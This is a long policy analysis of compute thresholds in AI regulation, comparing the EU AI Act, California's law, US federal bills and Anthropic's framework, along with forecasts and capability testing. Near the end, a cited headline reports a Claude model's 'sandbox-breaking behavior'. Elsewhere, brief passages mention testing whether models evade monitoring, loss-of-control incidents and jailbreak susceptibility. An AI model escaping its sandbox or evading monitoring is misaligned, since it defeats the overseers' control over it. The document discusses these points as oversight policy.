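The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes it is in this group. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the line or of learning that it will. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

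When it notifies the Commission, a provider can contest the presumption with evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the evidence does not persuade the Commission, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

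The Commission may also raise or lower the compute line to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does so through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block.

This is a sound way to use a crude indicator. Developers know the default in advance, and the Commission can correct the result for a single model or for all of them. But to make these corrections, the Commission needs staff who can judge a developer's technical evidence. The presumption only determines who has to show what, so if the evidence is weak on both sides, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP remains subject to the duties and a model below it usually remains exempt.

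### The American lines and their money conditions

American lawmakers have mostly set the line at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used that threshold for a duty to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use the same threshold.

The state laws combine the compute line with a revenue condition. In California, a company that trains a model above the line is a "frontier developer" with some basic duties. If it also has annual revenue above $500 million, it becomes a "large frontier developer" and has to do more, such as publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois also use revenue to single out the largest companies.

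In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the technology policy think tank FPF, the draft keeps the states' line of 10²⁶ but adds a revenue floor for ordinary frontier developers, which the state laws lack. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, puts the floor at $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers above it would have to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents. Those above $500 million would also need a published framework and outside audits. The transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so Congress would have to reconsider the scope as well.

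The sponsors changed the conditions again in the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July. The bill has no revenue floor for the lowest tier, while the higher tiers depend on both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would report critical incidents and publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large developers would also have a licensed outside body assess their safeguards continuously.

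| Scheme | Compute line | Who has the basic duties | Who has heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Every provider above the line, unless it rebuts the presumption | No further tier based on money |
| California | 10²⁶ | Every developer above the line | Revenue over $500 million a year |
| House draft, June 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $50 million a year | Revenue over $500 million a year |
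| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10²⁶ | Every developer above the line | Over 36 months, revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending; top tier over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10²⁵ | AI revenue over $500 million a year, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | No further tier based on money |

These conditions treat some developers very differently. Suppose a start-up has no products or revenue, spends $2 billion of its investors' money a year, and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's framework would impose all its duties on the start-up, because spending alone is enough. California would impose only the basic ones. The FRONTIER Act would keep it in the lowest tier however much it spent, because the higher tiers also require revenue. The June draft would not have covered it.

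This is a serious gap in a law about dangerous models, because a developer can build a very capable model before it has sold anything. Revenue shows whether a company can afford the paperwork, but spending is a better guide to what it can build, so the "or" in Anthropic's framework works better than the "and" in the FRONTIER Act. One provision of the bill does cover such a start-up, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the company earned.

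The FRONTIER Act would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower the compute threshold because they let developers train capable models with less compute. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP had become dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to them. States could not easily regulate these models themselves, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties in this area.

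Heim and Koessler would also raise the line if experience showed that the models it covers pose little risk, or if cheaper hardware brought in so many small developers that oversight became too costly. They would consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks. Because these factors can justify a higher or lower line, the official in charge needs to be able to move it in either direction.

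The bill requires a review at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. That is a long gap between reviews, because compute that grows fourfold a year increases sixteenfold in two years. The question is still hypothetical, because the bill remained in committee in September. LegiScan's legislative database entry, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that it was sent there on 23 July.

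### How many models a fixed line covers

Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest training run takes about 20 months to grow from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. As other developers reach the same scale, a line that once covered a handful of models comes to cover dozens.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated the number of models by forecasting total compute and then dividing it among individual models. They fitted their statistical model to data from 2017 to 2023 collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

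They began with all the computation that companies would use for AI. The historical data suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate analysis of chip supply and spending suggested 3.4 times. They gave the second figure three times as much weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year

Next they assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other uses.

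They then estimated the size of the largest training run, which in their simulations of past years took between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute. GPT-3 had taken 46 per cent in 2020, and Google's Minerva 15 per cent in 2022. This share limits how many models of that size can be trained in a year, to two if each uses half the compute and to 20 if each uses a twentieth.

Finally, they divided the compute among models of different sizes. In past years, each tenfold step up in model size had received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute in total. In 2023, for instance, about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra, the year's largest at 5 × 10²⁵. If such models averaged 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, there would have been six of them. Repeating the simulation with different growth rates and shares gave a range of counts for each line:

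| Line | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The median forecast implies about 135 new models above 10²⁵ in less than four years, an average of 37 a year, with more in the later years. If two officials needed three months to review each model, a regulator would need about 18 reviewers for the average year. Raising the line tenfold would cut the total at the end of 2028 by only about half, so a higher line saves less work than it seems to unless it keeps rising.

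These forecasts date from early 2025 and have wide intervals. Kumar and Manning point out that Epoch's dataset includes only models that meet a test of importance, such as a training cost above $1 million or many citations, so the true counts are probably higher, especially far below the frontier. But a particular law could cover fewer models. The EU, for example, would not regulate a model available only in China and may not treat image generators as general-purpose AI.

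The forecast counts only released models, so it is a poor guide to the workload under a law that also covers internal use. It also counts models rather than companies, while several of the American schemes sort companies by revenue or spending. Ten of the 81 models might come from one large developer with a single safety framework, and another ten from start-ups below every revenue or spending threshold.

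### Lines that move with the frontier

A legislature can keep the number of covered models steady by defining the line relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold. Their version covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the line would be 10²⁶. A completed run of 4 × 10²⁷ would then raise the line to 4 × 10²⁶.

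Their median forecast is that such a line would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. A regulator with a fixed budget could plan for that number, and smaller developers would stay below the line as training became cheaper.

The drawback is that a moving line measures a model's rank rather than its abilities. A model that could help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP while the line is at 10²⁶. If a rival then completes a run of 5 × 10²⁷, the line rises to 5 × 10²⁶ and the first developer loses its duties, though its model has not changed.

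A moving line also depends on information that companies prefer to keep secret. A developer can calculate its own compute, but it would also need its largest competitor's total to know whether the rule applied. The regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish a new line once a year. It could also keep the rule in force for any model it had once covered, though the list of covered models would then keep growing.

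For these reasons, a relative line is better for directing a regulator's attention within a stage than for triggering the next one. Some developer will always be within a factor of ten of the frontier, so a relative condition would be met from the first day. A law could use both kinds of line, with a fixed one for basic reporting and a relative one to select models for the most thorough outside review.

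### The dispute over 10²⁵

David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the lower line when Anthropic's draft bill became public in October 2026. In a post on X, quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

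He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei's second essay. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the training compute of the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line. Rules meant for the most advanced systems would then apply to developers of much weaker systems, and large companies could bear the cost more easily than small ones.

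Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is far below the frontier. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ in 2023, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ by late 2026, so his figure may be low. He is also right that start-ups can reach the line. A 10²⁵ FLOP run takes about 22 million chip-hours on A100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $45 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

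The revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's June framework answer most of the objection about small firms because, as Baker Botts explains, they limit the rules to the largest developers. The start-up with the $45 million training run would need more than 20 such runs a year to reach the $1 billion spending threshold. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* also describes the rules as aimed at the top of the industry.

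That answer only works if the law Congress passes includes the financial conditions. CNA reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill represents the framework's proposals, but Baker Botts attributes the conditions to the framework and does not say whether the bill repeats them. The text is also still changing. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rewrite the part on state laws. If the final version had a training-compute line of 10²⁵ and no financial conditions, Sacks's complaint about start-ups would be justified.

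His word "eventually" also matters, because a fixed sum covers more companies as AI budgets grow, just as a fixed compute line covers more models. For example, a start-up that spends $200 million a year and doubles its spending annually passes $1 billion in the third year. The yearly review in Anthropic's framework would let an agency adjust for this growth.

Small firms may have more reason to worry about the FRONTIER Act, even though its line is ten times higher. Its lowest tier has no money condition, and its definition adds the compute a developer uses to refine a model to the compute used to train the original. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and refines it could arguably count as a frontier developer and have to publish a transparency report. Kumar and Manning raise a similar possibility under the EU's rules for companies that modify models. Congress could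 avoid this by counting only the compute that the start-up adds, or by exempting small modifications.

With the money conditions in place, the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ mostly affects large companies that train medium-sized models. For example, a software company that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and whose biggest model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would fall under Anthropic's framework but not under a line of 10²⁶. The company can afford the tests, so cost is a weak argument against requiring them. Whether they are worth requiring depends on what a developer can now build with that much compute.

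## Why a fixed compute line loses its meaning

Lawmakers choose a compute line, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, because the models above it seem capable enough to need oversight. As methods improve, models below the line reach the same capability, so a fixed line exempts the kind of model it was written to cover. How soon this happens depends on how fast the compute needed for that capability falls and how quickly other developers catch up.

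### How capability rises while training compute does not

Better algorithms are the most general cause. A developer may remove useless text from the training data, change the design of the network, or find a better way to adjust the parameters at each step. Each improvement lets the same amount of computation produce a lower loss. Researchers express the gain as a multiplier:

effective compute = k × C

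Capability follows k × C, where C is the training compute actually used and k is how many times more compute the older methods would have needed for the same result, but the legal threshold applies only to C. If k triples every year, a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now will match a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at today's efficiency.

One such improvement is designing a model to use only some of its parameters for each token. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the gain at about threefold for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters and sixfold for one that uses a thirtieth.

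Reinforcement learning, in which the developer adjusts a model towards its successful attempts at a task, raises capability after pre-training has ended. The model may learn few new facts this way, but it gets better at using what it has already learned, by breaking problems into steps, checking its work and recovering from mistakes.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on this effect on 4 December 2026. He was answering OpenAI's plan to pace development by perplexity, which depends directly on pre-training loss. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), he compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests:

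| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had better pre-training than o1 and o3, but they scored higher because of what OpenAI did after pre-training. A limit on pre-training loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

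Kaplan was arguing against a rival's proposal and chose his own examples. His figures concern loss rather than compute, and reinforcement learning uses compute too, so they are strongest against a rule that counts only pre-training compute. California's law, like the FRONTIER Act, also counts compute used for later refinement, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025).

Even total training compute can fall from one model to a better one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, without published figures from OpenAI, that GPT-5 had probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, though it was more capable. Epoch thought this was because OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster by expanding its reinforcement learning than by repeating a huge pre-training run. It expected the decline to be temporary, since reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute once developers expand it far enough.

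Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs. As a rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per active parameter to produce one token, so a model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model reasons for a million tokens before it answers, it uses about a thousand times as much compute and can often solve a harder problem, but its training compute does not change.

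A user can also let the model try repeatedly. If one attempt at a task succeeds 5 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

Making repeated attempts works best when success is easy to recognise, as when a program either breaks into a computer or doesn't. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller than it would be if attempts were independent. Even so, a test with one attempt per task can greatly understate what a well-funded user could do.

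Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, a company that could run 10,000 copies of an agent at once could run 46,000 a year later without any further training.

Finally, a developer can train a smaller model to reproduce solutions generated by a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model learns more per token from worked solutions than from ordinary text, so it needs far less computation than the stronger model did to reach a similar level on the tasks they cover.

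Suppose the smaller model has 20 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then trains on 100 billion tokens written by a model with 400 billion active parameters. Training on these tokens adds 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and producing them takes about 8 × 10²². Even if the law counts the computation used to write the training data, the total is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The data's value comes from the original training of the stronger model, which counts toward that model's total. Distillation requires an existing stronger model, so it mostly spreads capabilities that someone else has reached first.

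These effects combine. Suppose better algorithms triple the value of each operation, and refinement is equivalent to a further fivefold increase in compute, the low end of the range that Heim and Koessler cited. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then match a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that had neither improvement. The two gains may overlap, which would make this estimate too high.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

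The most direct evidence that this has happened at the frontier comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. On 4 December, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, some of them much less. IT之家 (ITHome) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thought outsiders generally overestimated how much compute went into Claude.

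Nobody outside the company has audited the claim, and McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. "Most" also allows exceptions. The LessWrong post on model size guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, thirteen times the line. That is an outsider's speculation, but if it is right, Mythos 5 could be one of the exceptions.

Anthropic has an interest in the subject because the disclosure suggests that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, as McCandlish himself believes, and supports the lower line that Anthropic has recommended since June. But he also expects a line of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and he revealed information that companies normally keep secret, which are reasons to take the claim seriously. A legislature that wanted to rely on the claim could ask for the figures in confidence and have someone compare them with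 chip records.

If he is right, growth trends are a poor guide to how much compute a particular model used. The largest run may well be near the 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that fourfold yearly growth implies. But some frontier models would have used less than a thirtieth of that, so some of the most capable models can fall below a line set well under the largest run.

Forecasts of how many models a law will cover have the same weakness. Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a forecast of around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. A regulator that hired staff for 30 models might find far fewer and wrongly conclude that there was little to supervise.

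Epoch reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year. A developer can use that compute for experiments, serving customers and running AI agents that do research, none of which has to appear in the compute total for a single model.

### What California's review recommends

McCandlish cites a California review that he says found the 10²⁶ line had left incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face outside the law's scope. He appears to mean a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, which worked with four outside experts. The governor released it on 18 November with an announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

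The announcement leads with four measures, none of which is a new compute line: state power to order an emergency shutdown, baseline standards for all AI developers, continuous outside oversight, and authority to cap recursive self-improvement. McCandlish's summary of the finding comes from a company that wants the line lowered, so legislators should check it against the agency's report before citing it.

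Even a lower compute line might not have brought the incident within the law, because a law can cover the right model and still miss an incident if it defines reportable incidents too narrowly. Under the plan Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would also fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

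The plan covers how a company uses its compute. Developers would disclose how much they devote to automating AI development. Wiblin says they would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, and the state could cap the share going to AI systems that do AI research if it judged the risk unacceptable. He strongly supports the plan and regards this as its most important part. He also notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, left the cap out when he listed the measures he welcomed.

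These are still recommendations. California has a separate procedure for revising the line itself. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The state's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

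Reviewers need to know how quickly a given capability becomes cheaper to train. If the compute needed for it falls by a factor of r each year, the time for a tenfold fall is:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln r

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2027 would then need 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2029 at the slower rate, or in the spring of 2028 at the faster one.

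The estimate of a roughly threefold yearly fall comes from work on text prediction. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted equations to separate the effect of more computation and data from the remaining improvement over time, which they attributed to better algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between 5.3 and 1.8 times, so a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

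Text prediction leaves out most of what reinforcement learning adds, so the method probably understates recent progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, instead places models tested on different benchmarks on one capability scale and compares the compute that older and newer models needed to reach the same level. It estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year, though this figure is quite uncertain.

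*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, another LessWrong post, gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year. It sorts models into bands of capability and tracks the smallest training compute that has reached each band. At these rates, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in seven to ten months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall | Uncertainty | Time for a tenfold fall |
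|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 times | 2.1 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Test results on a common scale | about 6 times | wide | 1.3 years |
| LessWrong post | Least compute to reach each band of capability | 16 to 60 times | very wide; depends heavily on the method's settings | 7 to 10 months |

The catch-up method comes closest to measuring what a regulator needs to know, because a compute line fails as soon as one developer can reach a dangerous capability below it. Unlike text prediction, it also includes gains from distillation. But it is the least reliable of the three methods. In a discussion of the post, its author disputed a critic's claim that two large models had driven the result. Without one of them, Grok 3, the estimate for one band was still a fall of 3.5 orders of magnitude (about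 3,000-fold) a year. That answers the criticism about Grok 3, but the figure is hard to believe as a general rate. The same discussion acknowledges that the results span a wide interval and change a lot with choices that should matter little.

Another problem with using any single rate is that efficiency gains can depend on a model's scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested important improvements in small models and could explain only a small part of the efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated. They found that some improvements help much more at large scale, above all the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Progress for small models may therefore have been far slower than the averages imply. If so, a line well below the frontier will keep its meaning longer than a line near it.

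Officials can reasonably plan on a rate of 3 to 6 times a year, though the catch-up estimates suggest the change could come within a year. They should also expect the rate to vary. McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

### How soon others have the same capability

The efficiency estimates describe how much compute a capability needs, but not how soon others will have it. The lag between closed frontier models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gives a rough idea of that delay. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had a cyber score that closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier.

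A lag that short leaves little time for a staged scheme. If a closed model shows a dangerous cyber capability in January and the next governance stage begins six months later, an open model may be close to the same score by then. Its developer may be in another country, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Yearly reviews of the compute line are nearly two such lags apart, and the FRONTIER Act's reviews, held every two years, are between three and four lags apart.

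The lag is a difference in dates, so it doesn't show how much compute GLM-5.3 used. It also applies only to cyber capabilities, and two models with the same score may differ in how well they carry out a real attack. The spread of a capability also doesn't immediately lead to more harm. Epoch also found in October that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, though that was only four months earlier.

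A model below the compute line can also be risky for reasons other than its capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's line, even though the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models.

### Hooker's case against compute lines

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the broadest case against compute lines in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to track.

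Part of her evidence was that small models often outperform larger ones. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters from her own lab, beat the earlier BLOOM, which had 176 billion. She also pointed to gains that training compute doesn't reflect, such as better data, refinement after pre-training, and techniques that let a model use more computation when it answers. Models specialised in biology can also be risky in their field with far less compute than a general-purpose language model uses.

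Hooker also doubted that anyone could choose the right number in advance. Forecasters have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, and the governments that had picked 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ had given little evidence for their choice. If governments kept compute as an indicator, she wanted regulators to adjust the threshold as the field changed and combine it with other measures of risk.

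Much of this criticism doesn't undermine Heim and Koessler's use of compute as a first filter, because a filter doesn't have to measure risk. It can still work when small models beat older large ones, as long as the most dangerous current models are still above the line.

In 2024 it was reasonable to assume that the most capable models would also be the ones trained with the most compute. That assumption is now in doubt, because McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a line of 10²⁶ would miss some of the most capable models. Suppose ten models released in a year could carry out a serious network attack, and only four of them are above the line. The regulator could test those four thoroughly and still know nothing about the other six.

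Hooker's objections are weaker against a lower line used only as a filter. No regulator can test every model, and a model trained with 10²² FLOP is still very unlikely to match the best models of 2026. So compute remains useful for ruling out the many models far too small to match the frontier, though a regulator needs another way to find the small specialised models that Hooker worried about.

### Repairing the line

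The simplest fix is to lower the line. A tenfold cut gains about 2.1 years if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, or about 1.3 years if it falls by a factor of 6. After that, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when the legislature changed the law can again appear below the line. A lower line also covers more models, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition puts unnecessary rules on relatively benign ones.

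A legislature could instead let the line fall automatically. If it divided 10²⁶ by three every year, the line would be at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 4 × 10²³ after five. By then it would cover many ordinary models, so an official would still have to decide when it should stop falling. The legislature would also be assuming that the capability level that worries it stays the same, though society may have become better at defending itself.

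In its scheduled reviews, California's Department of Technology has to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. These criteria are sensible, but all three favour compute over capability tests, which nobody can run before a model exists. The department might therefore keep an indicator that is easy to verify even after it no longer picks out the right models. It should also ask each year how many of the most capable models fall below the line.

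The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature then has to act on them. If that takes a year, the compute requirement will have fallen another three- to sixfold at the planning rates. Delegating the change to an agency, as the EU does, shortens the delay but gives officials more power over who has to comply.

Rules that apply to whole companies avoid some of this. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing duties on traits of the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, rather than on each model's compute. A covered company would have duties for everything it builds.

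California's present law has a revenue condition, but it matters only for companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute line, as the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* sets out. A company that earned $50 billion a year and trained thirty models with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, each below the line, would not be a frontier developer, even though it used 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. A condition based on the company's total compute or spending would include it.

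Company-based rules would miss a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply, for example by training it on the outputs of a stronger one. A legislature can cover such firms by keeping a model-based line alongside the company condition. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

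Tracking inference would cover what happens after training. California's proposed reports on how companies divide their compute are a good start, because they would let a regulator see whether a developer was moving compute from training to large numbers of research agents, even if no model came near the line. But the law has to define AI research carefully, because the purpose of each hour of use is much harder to verify than total compute. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments at night, and Wiblin warns that a company could relabel its research to stay within a cap.

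A definition based on capability would be the most direct fix. If the law defines the threshold by what a model can do, it applies whether the ability came from pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or another model's outputs. Kaplan recommends benchmarking capabilities after training, testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring, measuring how much AI speeds up research, and having evaluators inside the companies. A regulator could then use compute to decide which models to test first, and the test results to decide which duties apply.

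## Testing for dangerous capabilities

A model's capabilities have to be tested, because no record shows them the way chip records show how much computation its training took. Testers must turn a phrase such as "can help a novice make a biological weapon" into a set of tasks and a pass level, and someone must then decide what an unclear result means.

### From a threshold to a test

In 2024 most thresholds came from AI companies, which had explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed a method. (He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) A capability qualifies if it meets five conditions:

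- there is a plausible account of how it would lead to harm;
- adequate safeguards could be hard to build, since a company can adopt easy ones at once;
- the damage could be very large, with a real chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion;
- the description is definite enough to guide the design of a test;
- models might acquire the capability fairly soon.

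The damage estimate has to allow for society's response. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their defences after the first cases.

Karnofsky identified six candidate capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: guiding a non-expert through making one, and raising a moderately resourced state's programme to the level of top experts. Two concern cyberattacks: giving such a state the abilities of the best intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery of serious software flaws. The last two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

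The non-expert case shows how to turn a threshold into a test. The harm is the release of a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars in lost output, gives a sense of the scale. The actor is the college-educated non-expert from Karnofsky's earlier example. The bottleneck is knowledge, because Karnofsky thinks a person with the right experience could plausibly make some of these weapons on a modest budget from obtainable materials. A model is therefore dangerous if it can replace an expert adviser. If the bottleneck were access to DNA synthesis instead, testing the model's advice would not show whether it removed that bottleneck.

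Next, testers choose tasks, concentrating on the hardest parts of the work. Karnofsky suggests starting from a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. In this case, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe project as difficult as making the weapon. Tests that are easier to run, such as sets of questions, should then cover skills needed to pass the limit eval. If a model passes the limit eval, Karnofsky would assume there is a strong possibility that it has the capability, because no harder test is practical.

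The pass level needs a number, and scores on separate tasks can mislead. Suppose the work has five independent steps, and a model raises a novice's chance of completing each from 40 to 60 per cent:

0.4⁵ ≈ 1.0 per cent, and 0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8 per cent

The novice is only one and a half times as likely to complete any single step, but nearly eight times as likely to finish. The chance of finishing is still below a pass level of 10 per cent. Testers who looked only at the separate steps might miss both facts.

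The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out the most the model can do. Testers should switch off its refusals, give it the tools an attacker would have, and allow many attempts. The tools matter more than they used to. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023 but can now browse the web, run code and operate computers.

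Finally, the stricter duties should start below the score at which the danger begins, to allow for capabilities the test misses. If better tools have typically added 15 points to a model's score within six months of its release, and the danger begins at 60, the duties should start at 45. Otherwise, a model could score below 60 in January and above it in June without any further training.

Some capabilities need a different test design. No human expert sets the standard for finding software flaws at an extraordinary rate, so Karnofsky would give vulnerability researchers the model and see whether they find many more flaws than before. Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser comes fairly close to this. A Mozilla engineer says Claude Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking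 behavior* (2026). But that compares a model with its predecessor, while Karnofsky's test would compare researchers who have the model with researchers who don't.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes by hugobowne, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background and adds that the weapon must have the potential for catastrophic damage.

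OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels for each risk, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines its levels by the expected harm a model adds.

| Developer | Known biological weapons | Novel biological weapons | Cyber |
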